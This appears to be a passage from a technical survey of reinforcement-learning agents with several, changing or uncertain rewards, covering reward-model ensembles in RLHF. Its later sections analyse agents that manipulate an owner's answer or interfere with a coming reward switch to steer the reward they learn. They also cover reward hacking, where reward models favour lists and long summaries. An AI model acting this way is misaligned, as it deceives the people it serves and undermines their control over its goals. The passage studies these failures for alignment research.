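A better remedy is to have each module predict what the whole agent will do. If a′ is the action that the agent will actually take in the next state s′, module j learns

$$Q_j(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_j+\gamma\,Q_j(s',a')\big]$$

Summing this over the modules gives the usual equation for a single learner whose reward is the sum of the r_j. The learning algorithm Sarsa works this way. Russell and Zimdars report in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that Sarsa modules lead to a globally optimal policy, while local Q-learning does not. Laroche and colleagues tested a similar method in a maze like that of Pac-Man, where the reward was 1 for each fruit and −10 for touching a ghost. The method scored well and tolerated noise. With modules that assumed random future moves, the agent was too cautious to collect the fruit near the ghosts.

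The repaired agent maximises one fixed reward, the sum, so its behaviour depends on the units in which each reward is expressed. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten lowered the rabbit's score, because avoiding the wolf then outweighed eating. A programmer who combined modules written by different people could easily cause this problem by accident.

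Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that no arbitrator can be perfect. The proof uses the same mathematics as Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Suppose there are at least three actions, and an arbitrator accepts any set of modules, follows them when they all prefer the same action, ranks two actions without regard to a third, and ignores changes in a module's units. One module's preferences must then always decide the action.

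Simpkins and Isbell accept a dictator but make it a learner separate from the modules. Their arbitrator, Arbi-Q, learns which module to follow in each state from its own reward, which is 1 when the rabbit eats, 0.5 when it survives a step without eating, and 0 when the wolf catches it. Arbi-Q doesn't use the modules' values, so changing their units doesn't affect it. It scored about as well as summing the modules' values did when their units matched. The test somewhat favoured Arbi-Q, because the score was the same reward it had trained on, and the summing agent had never trained on that reward. The designer still has to write a single reward for the whole agent, as the collapse argument would predict, but the modules that choose the movements learn from other rewards.

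### Agents that take the reward as an input

Needs such as hunger are known in advance, but an owner may want a trained agent to do tasks nobody listed beforehand. One solution is a conditioned policy, which takes the current goal or weighting as input.

Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe hindsight experience replay, a way to train such a policy on goals. The reward is 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, and the program stores each step with the goal at the time. When it trains on the stored steps, it replaces some of the goals with places the agent reached. A courier that set out for number 14 but ended up at number 16 learns from that trip how to reach number 16.

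Friedman and Fontaine apply the same idea to weights. For each real step, their program also stores copies with different weightings of the reward vector and the rewards those weightings would have given. They tested it on a particle that had to travel 90 units along a line, with one reward for speed and one for saving fuel. A single policy adjusted sensibly to any weighting, but not optimally. When fuel mattered a lot, the best plan was to accelerate hard, coast and then brake hard, but the trained agent accelerated gently. When only fuel mattered, the agent should have stayed still, but it drifted.

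Successor features allow a switch by arithmetic. The designer chooses a list of features φ and assumes that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of them, r = w·φ. For each policy π that it stores, the agent learns how much of each feature it will collect:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a)=w\cdot\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$$

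The second equation gives the value of a stored policy under any new weights with no further learning. The agent then uses generalised policy improvement, which means taking the action that looks best under any of its stored policies π_i:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\;\max_i\; w\cdot\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

If the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good under the new weights as every stored policy. If a courier has a policy for each of the three routes and weights speed and care equally, routes A, B and C score 5, 3 and 3. When its owner changes the weights to 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for care, the scores become 2, 4.8 and 3, and the courier immediately switches from A to B. It still never takes C, for the same reason that no weighting chose C before.

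The result can fall short of the best possible policy because the agent assumes that after its next action it will follow one stored policy from then on. Suppose a courier has one policy for collecting letters and another for collecting parcels, and its new reward counts both equally. At the first junction it can turn left for 10 letters, turn right for 10 parcels, or go straight on to a second junction. There it can take one final street, which has either 8 letters, 8 parcels, or 7 of each. Neither stored policy would choose the mixed street, so the courier estimates that going straight on will yield only 8 items. It therefore turns left or right at the first junction and collects 10 items, when it could have collected 14.

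Forward-backward representations remove the need to choose the features by hand. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, begin with a quantity M^π(s, a, s′, a′), the discounted number of times that an agent starting with action a in state s and then following π can expect to take action a′ in state s′. Multiplying these expected visits by any reward and adding them up gives the value of π under that reward. Since each reward may require a different policy, they train a whole family of policies π_z, where z is a list of d numbers, and two neural networks, F (forward) and B (backward), such that

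$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$$

Here ρ is the proportion of the training data at each state and action. Training uses no reward at all, only observed moves. When somebody later supplies a reward r, the agent calculates

$$z_R=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\,B(s,a)$$

and follows the policy π_z for z = z_R. Substituting the first equation into the formula for value shows that this policy's value is F(s, a, z_R)ᵀz_R. The policy already picks the action with the highest such value in every state, so no change could improve it, and it is optimal.

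Exact solutions exist in a finite environment if d is at least roughly the number of states times the number of actions. With a smaller d, the agent cannot distinguish some rewards, and it treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. If the average error in F and B is at most ε and no reward exceeds 1 in size, the policy's return is within 3ε/(1 − γ) of the best possible return, or within 300ε at γ = 0.99.

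In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, a list of about 100 numbers was enough for navigation. Their agent compared well with goal-conditioned methods at reaching single targets in mazes, in Ms. Pac-Man and with a simulated robot arm. For more complicated rewards they give only qualitative examples, in which the agent got the long-range behaviour right but blurred rewards that were close together. They assume that the agent explores effectively before any reward arrives, and warn that an agent trained for all rewards may not be the best at a particular one.

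These methods differ in the rewards that an agent can switch to without retraining:

| Agent | Can switch to | Cannot switch to |
|---|---|---|
| One homeostatic learner | Whichever need its drive favours, within the range of internal states it has trained on | A need that its drive leaves out, or a setpoint that is not an input |
| Q-learning modules, summed | New weights on the existing modules | A need without a module |
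| Sarsa modules, summed | None exactly, since their values describe the agent's old behaviour | New weights or a new module |
| Goal-conditioned policy | A new target of the kind it has trained on | Weighted combinations of targets, or places to avoid on the way |
| Weight-conditioned policy | New weights on the same rewards | A new reward, or a rule other than a weighted sum |
| Successor features | Any weighted sum of the features, with quality depending on the stored policies | A reward that the features cannot express |
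| Forward-backward | In principle any bounded reward for states and actions | A reward that its d numbers cannot capture |

None of the methods in the table can handle certain changes. They cannot follow Alice's rule that the courier must turn the same way at both junctions unless the state recorded the first turn during training. They also learn with a particular discount factor, so a user who wants the agent to look further ahead has to retrain it unless the discount factor was also an input. Friedman and Fontaine leave adding that input for future work.

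A user can also switch off part of an agent's reward. *Strategy Masking* (2025) divides an agent's value estimates into dimensions for specific behaviours and masks some of them when the agent acts, which steers it away from behaviour the user does not want. If the remaining values are based on the agent continuing its old behaviour, masking will change its next action but won't correct its plans.

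### Dithering and abandoned plans

An agent that can switch at any moment may switch too often. Suppose a robot always serves its larger need and stays where it is when the two are equal. Food and water are far apart, each walk between them raises both needs by 1, and each bite or sip lowers one need by 1. The robot starts at the food with both needs at 5. After one bite, thirst is the larger need, so it walks to the water, arriving with hunger at 5 and thirst at 6. After two sips, hunger is larger and it walks back. It repeats this indefinitely, with its needs between 4 and 6. If it instead stayed until the need it was serving reached zero, then after the first few walks it would walk just as often, but its needs would never exceed 2.

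A designer can reduce dithering by making the robot keep serving one need until the other exceeds it by some margin, which must be small enough for an emergency to interrupt a meal. She can avoid choosing a margin by training the robot on a fixed reward for both needs, with a discount factor high enough to take the whole walk between them into account, since walking then lowers the expected return of every switch. Arbi-Q could also learn to avoid dithering, but only if its state includes whether a task is under way.

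Switching can also waste work that was worth doing under the earlier reward. For example, the courier that follows the speed reward on weekdays and the care reward at weekends can move parcels to a forward depot on Friday. This lowers its speed score by 2 points but would raise it by 5 on Saturday if the speed reward still applied. If the courier plans as though the speed reward will last, it moves the parcels. On Saturday it follows the care reward, takes another route and never uses the depot. Each day's policy was optimal for that day's reward, but the courier has lost 2 points of speed and gained nothing in care.

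An agent can abandon its plans in the same way under a reward that never changes, if it discounts inconsistently. Suppose it divides each reward by one plus the number of steps it has to wait, which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. Ten steps before a turning, it compares a reward of 10 at the turning with a reward of 15 two steps beyond it. They are worth 10/11 = 0.91 and 15/13 = 1.15, so it plans to continue to the larger reward. When it reaches the turning, they are worth 10 and 5, so it takes the smaller one. Discounting by a constant factor γ per step avoids this reversal because the ratio between the two values stays the same as the agent approaches.

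An agent can avoid starting such plans by predicting how it will behave later. On Friday the courier would still judge the depot by speed, but it would expect to take the careful route on Saturday, predict that using the depot would save no time, and leave the parcels where they are. This doesn't require the designer to weigh speed against care. She does have to weigh them if she wants the best plan for the whole week, and the weekly total is then a single fixed reward with the day of the week included in the state. Predicting the switch also gives the courier a reason to interfere with it if it can, because it would do better by Friday's speed reward if the care reward never took over.

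## Acting under uncertainty about which reward is right

The courier that changes rewards by the day always knows which reward applies. Suppose instead that its owner wants either only speed or only care, and the courier gives each a probability of one half.

### When uncertainty changes nothing

The simplest response is to maximise expected reward, averaging over the candidate rewards as well as over chance. If b(R) is the probability of reward function R, then

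$$\sum_R b(R)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad \bar R=\sum_R b(R)\,R$$

because the order of summing and averaging makes no difference. The right-hand side is the ordinary expected return for one reward function, the average R̄. An agent whose belief stays fixed therefore acts exactly as if it had the single reward R̄. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning in this way ignores the uncertainty altogether.

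Uncertainty affects behaviour only if the agent may learn more, is averse to risk, or deliberately keeps its options open. Two common rules for a cautious agent are maximin, which looks at each route's lowest return under any candidate reward, and minimax regret, which looks at its largest regret:

| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return if the owner wants speed | 10 | 0 | 3 | A |
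| Return if the owner wants care | 0 | 6 | 3 | B |
| Expected return | 5 | 3 | 3 | A |
| Lowest return | 0 | 0 | 3 | C |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 6 | 10 | 7 | A |

Route C has a regret of 7 if the owner wants speed, for example, because A would have earned 10 and C earns 3. If the courier may choose at random, it can reduce its largest average regret to 3.75 by taking A with probability 5/8 and B with probability 3/8. (Minimax regret can also range over possible environments instead of rewards.)

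These choices depend on how the candidate rewards compare with one another, which the probabilities do not determine. Doubling every care return changes the choice from A to B under expected return and from A to C under minimax regret. Maximin also depends on where each reward's zero is set. If the designer adds 6 to the care return of every route, the routes keep the same order under the care reward, but their lowest returns become 6, 0 and 3, so maximin picks A.

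### What an answer is worth

If the courier can ask its owner before setting out, it will take A after one answer and B after the other. Its expected reward is then (10 + 6)/2 = 8, compared with 5 if it leaves without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 3.

An unreliable answer is worth less. If the owner's answer is right 80% of the time, the courier's expected return is 6.4. If it is right only 60% of the time, asking is worth nothing, because the courier should take A whatever she says. Even after she answers "care", A has an expected return of 4 and B only 3.6.

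A courier that asks its owner still maximises a fixed quantity, the expected return under its initial belief. The owner's answer becomes part of the courier's state, so maximising that quantity leads it to A after one answer and to B after the other. The designer has to specify the candidate rewards, their probabilities and how to interpret the answer, but she no longer has to know in advance which route is best.

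An assistance game extends this to a working relationship. A person and an agent act to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, and the agent learns about it from what she says and does. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an agent in this position as balancing three concerns: earning reward now, learning about the true reward, and staying able to pursue that reward once it knows more. The agent can't wait until it has learned the whole reward before acting. The owner of a household robot would be annoyed if it had to find out how she wants her walls painted before it would bake a cake.

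Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the courier could cut across a lawn. Crossing is worth 4 if the owner doesn't mind and −6 if she does, and both are equally likely, so it is worth −1 on average. Going round is worth 0. If the courier waits at the edge and lets her decide, it gets 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. This reason disappears if the courier becomes certain of what she wants, and it weakens if she often decides wrongly. It also depends on the courier being unable to manipulate her answer.

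### Keeping options open

Planning for everything an agent might learn takes a lot of computation. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, existing methods for such planning also work only in environments where the agent doesn't need to preserve options. They therefore use a shortcut, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced to limit an agent's side effects.

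AUP gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and penalises it for reducing its ability to pursue them. Let Q_r(s, a) be the most that the agent could go on to earn under auxiliary reward r after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The impact of an action is

$$\text{Impact}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big]$$

This version counts only losses of ability, whereas Turner and colleagues' original also counts gains. The original method subtracts λ times the impact from the task reward at every step, so the agent avoids any plan that would have a large impact at some point. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action:

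$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)\big]$$

Their agent can start such a plan and pause just before the step that would close off an option.

Suppose a kitchen robot has enough flour for one dish, and its owner wants either cake or toast, with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, the right dish earns a reward of 1. Both dishes start with dough, so making dough has no impact, and the robot makes it. Baking the cake then has an expected return of 0.5, but it also has an impact of 0.5, because it makes toast impossible. Waiting has the same expected return and no impact, so the robot stops after making the dough. If the owner might also want pasta, which the robot makes directly from flour, even making dough has an impact, and the robot leaves the flour alone.

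AUP does not include an estimate of when the robot is likely to learn more. If the owner has gone on holiday and the dough will spoil, the robot should bake something, but the penalty still makes it wait. The designer has to choose λ to reflect how useful waiting is likely to be.

### The designer's reward as evidence

Inverse reward design arrives at a belief over rewards by assuming that the designer's reward probably works well in the environment where she tested it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write each reward as a weighted sum of features, such as how many steps a robot spends on each type of terrain. If w is the true list of weights and w̃ is the list that the designer wrote, they assume that

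$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here φ̃ lists the average feature totals of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment, so w · φ̃ is how well the robot does there by the true standard. A higher β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

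Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. If the training environment contains no wet grass, the total for wet grass is zero whichever reward she writes, so the weight on wet grass affects neither the numerator nor Z(w). If the weights are also independent in the prior P(w), seeing her reward doesn't change the robot's belief about that weight.

Calculating Z exactly is impractical because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every possible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate Z from a sample of rewards or treat the designer's reward, w̃, as a set of demonstrations. In the second method, the robot works out how it would behave under w̃ in training, treats β copies of that behaviour as expert demonstrations, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

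The researchers tested both methods in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. In harder versions, the robot received only 50 numbers for each square, with no feature for lava. They counted how often a robot entered lava.

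Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. All of them did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had learned only dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots, and the robots using inverse reward design had to infer the designer's intentions from the classifier's labels instead of the original numbers describing the terrain. The comparison did not include a robot that just avoided unfamiliar terrain, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from inferring the designer's intentions.

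The robots also needed a cautious planning rule, since maximising expected reward would have ignored their uncertainty about lava. They drew a sample of reward weights w_i from their belief and chose the path ξ with the highest total under the worst weights at each step:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\min_i\, w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

Taking the minimum over the whole path worked less well, because the sample then had to contain a single reward that scored every dangerous terrain badly. With separate minimums, a different sampled reward could rule out each terrain.

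As with the courier, maximin required a zero point for each candidate reward. The researchers tried three and got the best results by giving the average behaviour from training a score of zero under every candidate. They expect the best choice to vary from case to case. They acknowledge that a robot this cautious will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They think letting the robot ask the designer further questions will be important.

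### When two sources disagree

Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always chooses cake. A program that learns her preferences from her words and one that learns them from her actions will each assign high confidence to a different reward function, so at least one will be wrong.

Multiplying the two likelihoods, the usual Bayesian method, works badly here. Suppose one source puts the weight of some feature at 9 and the other at −9, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior and normally distributed errors, the combined belief is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71. That is narrower than either source, and it would be just as narrow if the two had agreed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a conflict to produce a broader belief, and propose four requirements:

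1. The belief should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
2. It should include trade-offs between those of the two sources.
3. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the rewards in the belief should lead to it too.
4. It should give the behaviours that the two sources favour about the same probability.

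Their example for the second requirement is an assistant booking a flight. Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest. The available flights cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. If the assistant considers only the two extreme rewards, it will ask about the $1 and $9 flights, even though she might want one of the other two.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which combines the behaviour that two rewards produce instead of averaging their weights. It simulates an agent that follows the first reward on a random share of its runs and the second on the rest, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different shares produces a distribution over rewards. They prove that an agent following any reward in this distribution does at least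 as well, by the true reward, as one following the worse of the two original rewards. MIRD satisfies the third and fourth requirements but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, also mixes in rewards that combine features from both sources. It satisfies the first two requirements and the fourth, but only a weak version of the third.

No method can fully satisfy all four, because the first and third can require opposite actions. In one test with a simulated kitchen robot using AUP, one source gave 3 points for cake and the other gave 3 for toast, while both gave 1 for pasta. If both high scores are wrong, the owner wants pasta and the robot should save the flour. If she does want cake or toast, it should make dough. Methods that met the first requirement saved the flour, while MIRD made dough. The designer therefore has to decide which kind of mistake is more likely before choosing a method.

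The tests were small, with five runs for each method, and did not examine how well the resulting beliefs work when a robot can ask questions. MIRD and MIRD-IF were best at stopping one source from dominating merely because its numbers were larger, but they sometimes left the robot doing nothing.

### Ensembles of reward models

According to *RewardUQ* (2026), developers of language models usually represent uncertainty about reward with an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores differ more when the uncertainty is greater. The models often differ only in their random seeds. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

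Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three approximate or are limits of a single pessimistic formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\text{Var}(r)}{2\beta}$$

Here β is the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score, so a model with more freedom to change needs a more pessimistic reward. The variance approximation can be very inaccurate when β is small. Route A, which is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, scores 3.80 by the exact formula and 3.75 by the approximation when β is 10. When β is 1, the exact score is 0.69, but the approximation gives −7.5, which is lower than the route's worst possible return.

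In an encouraging early test, Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on preferences from a much larger one, which stood in for human judgement, and reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. When a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers and returned the one that a single reward model scored highest, the true score eventually fell as the number of answers grew. The lowest-score and variance rules prevented this, but the mean did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the starting model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

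Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested more varied ensembles on human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. A larger reward model trained on the same data then compared summaries chosen from many attempts with the original model's summaries. The chosen summaries won 90% of comparisons when picked by the largest ensembles with different pretraining, 87.3% when picked by ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when picked by single reward models.

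Using the lowest or median score required first fixing each reward model's zero point. Training on comparisons teaches a reward model only the difference between the scores of two answers to a prompt, so adding any constant to all its scores for that prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. A small penalty during training kept each pair's scores centred near zero.

Even the most varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. With training for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. The members agreed about these answers because they all extrapolated in the same way to text unlike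 their training data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared mistakes limit an ensemble. If J judges have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ between them, the error of their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Adding judges reduces the first term, but the total approaches ρσ² instead of zero. In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

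Disagreement among the judges does not reveal errors they all share. If every judge overrates lists by the same amount, their scores are the same as accurate judges would give if lists really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can tell these cases apart from the scores alone, so developers need outside evidence of quality.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a bound that explains why averaging rewards helps when the averaged reward is close to the true one. But averaging over more training runs brings the result closer to the expected reward across such runs, which can still differ from the true reward if the runs share a bias.

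Other recent tests also found modest or uneven benefits. Afrin and Shihab tried every combination of five judges on mathematics problems, with 32 attempted answers per problem. The share of problems for which they chose a correct answer was 2.8 percentage points higher with all five judges than with one, and none of the more elaborate rules for combining scores clearly beat the mean. Selecting by the mean score of all five gave a correct answer for 12 of 120 test problems, although 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. The model that wrote the answers was weak, so these figures may not apply to stronger models.

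*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested ensembles over repeated rounds of collecting preferences and training. It found "no free lunch" in combining reward models from different rounds. Larger reward models gained more from being combined, and by the fourth round their ensembles nearly matched pooling all the data. Starting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust approach.

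Developers can also train a single reward model adversarially to be pessimistic, as in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). When a language model wrote 16 film reviews at a time and kept the best, the pessimistic reward model raised its win rate against human-written reviews from 28.4% to 38.2%. With 128 reviews the gain was smaller, from 34.2% to 36.8%. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset made reasoning models exploit their reward more when they later trained on their own answers.

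### Giving several answers

If an agent can give several answers, it can cover more than one candidate reward. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to train language models that keep producing varied answers. Their method, ROSA, draws n answers from the policy and a reward function R from the belief, and maximises the average score of the best answer:

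$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\max_i R(Y_i)\Big]$$

Suppose the courier independently proposes two routes, and the owner picks the one she prefers. If it always proposes A, both proposals are the same and the expected return is 5. The best policy proposes A with probability 5/8 and B with probability 3/8, for an expected return of 6.125. Each proposal alone has an expected return of only 4.25, but the two together are more likely to include the route she wants.

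Taking the maximum is one example of a concave objective, in which a second success adds less than the first. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the case where several candidate rewards are equally likely and each gives 1 to its own single correct answer and 0 to everything else. They prove that a policy that gives all the correct answers equal probability maximises any objective that rises with the number of successes, but by less each time.

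When the objective is the maximum reward among n answers, the best policy favours the answer that is more likely to be right. If two candidate rewards have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the policy gives their answers the same probabilities when n = 2, but 0.57 and 0.43 when n = 4. Diversity lowers expected reward in this example, contrary to the abstract's claim. With n = 2, a single answer from the varied policy is right 58% of the time, while always giving the likelier answer would be right 70% of the time.

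In one experiment, two rewards were opposites, so their average was always zero and ordinary training learned nothing. ROSA learned to produce both kinds of answer. In another, eight judges scored answers to mathematics problems, but only six, three or one of them had the correct solution, depending on the version of the experiment. ROSA was more robust than ordinary training and than two pessimistic rules, one using the lowest score and the other the mean minus the standard deviation. Pessimism can do badly here because one mistaken judge is enough to give a correct answer the lowest score. For each judge, ROSA needs only one of its answers to be satisfactory, but someone still has to pick the correct one.

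### When the right reward is not in the set

All these methods can fail if none of the candidate rewards is close to what people want. Suppose the courier considers only speed and care, but its owner mainly wants it not to wake the neighbours. When the courier asks which of the two she prefers, she says "care", and it becomes certain that the quietest route has no special value. More evidence can make this worse, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another and gradually gives nearly all the probability to whichever fits best. The calculation that made a question worth 3 cannot include the value of discovering a reward the courier never considered.

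Inverse reward design has this weakness too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it cannot be expected to work well unless the prior covers a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if Lavaland described terrain by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values probably could not express what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any space of true rewards for which the agent can perform Bayesian inference, but it still assumes the true reward is in that space.

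A designer can add candidate rewards to the set, but maximin becomes more cautious with each one. If every available action scores badly under some candidate, maximin may leave the agent no good choice. The designer could also set aside some probability for "none of these", but that will not affect expected reward until she specifies how an unknown reward would score each action. The courier could still use that probability to decide when to ask an open question instead of offering two choices.

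AUP does not need the true reward to be among its candidates. If the robot preserves the flour for pasta, it also preserves it for pizza, even if pizza is not one of the goals it considers. This protection depends on the unknown goal needing the same things as the known ones. If the robot considers only cake and toast, it will turn the flour into dough and make pasta impossible.

For language models, outside evidence can show that every reward model in an ensemble is wrong, but measuring how wrong they are takes a lot of it. Afrin and Shihab propose checking the ensemble against two independent measures of quality and using the results to calculate an upper bound on how much worse the chosen answer could be than the best one. On mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, the 80 prompts they set aside for this check gave a bound too loose to be informative. They estimate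 that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

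## Incentives to influence which reward is learned

A courier that asks its owner whether she wants speed or care expects a return of 8 at even odds, provided that it can't affect her answer. Suppose that it can. For a cost of 1, it can mention an impatient customer just before asking, and she will then always say "speed". If the courier scores itself by whichever reward it ends up with, it expects 10 − 1 = 9, so it pays:

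| Plan | Courier's own score | Return if she wants speed | Return if she wants care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take route A without asking | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Pay 1 to make her say "speed", then take A | 9 | 9 | −1 |

The last plan is the worst when judged by what the owner wants. If she wants speed, it earns 9 when the courier could have earned 10, and if she wants care, it earns −1 when the courier could have earned 6. Even taking route A without asking would earn one point more in either case.

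A courier that treated her answer only as evidence would not do this. It would know that once she hears about the customer, she says "speed" regardless of what she wants, so it would still give each reward a probability of one half and value the plan at 4. The courier in the table goes wrong because, under its learning rule, the right reward is whichever one she names, however the courier obtained her answer.

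### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. They describe a learning process as a rule that turns any complete history h of actions and observations into probabilities P(R | h) for the possible reward functions. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

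$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

The policy affects which history occurs, and the history affects both how much each reward function pays and which one counts.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward and the agent only discovers those facts. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that, for every history,

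$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

A process is unriggable if it meets a weaker condition, that the agent's policy makes no difference to the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

from any point in the history onwards. The courier's process is riggable, because asking plainly gives an even mixture of the speed and care rewards, while paying gives the speed reward alone.

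Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal pays 10 and the doctor goal pays 1. Whether the child can influence or rig the process depends on what the parents might say:

- If the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
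- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because both choices give the child an even chance of each goal. But it is influenceable. When the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on whom it asks, so no fact about the parents settles the goal beforehand.
- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child picks its own goal by picking a parent.

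In the last case, the child would ask its mother even if it lost 1 point by doing so, since its score would be 9 instead of 1. Asking its father would have given it one more point under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that some other policy would certainly do better under every reward function the process could select. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this. The best policy under a riggable process does not always do it either. However, they prove that a process is riggable exactly when one could replace its reward functions with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

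An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behaviour. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping sides, so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Each reward has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

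Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that gives the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes also lead to the same best behaviour, so the chess player's problem remains under the matching process. A process can therefore be uninfluenceable and still tie the wrong rewards to the facts. For the child whose parents answer independently, the matching process can involve a goal that neither parent asked for. If both parents would say "banker", the goal is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

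The definitions also cover only the choice of reward. If a courier's reward is always the customer's rating, nothing it does can change which reward applies. Its learning process is therefore uninfluenceable, but it still has a reason to pester customers for high ratings.

### Rewards from a world that did not happen

Armstrong and colleagues can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on what would have happened under a default policy π₀:

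$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

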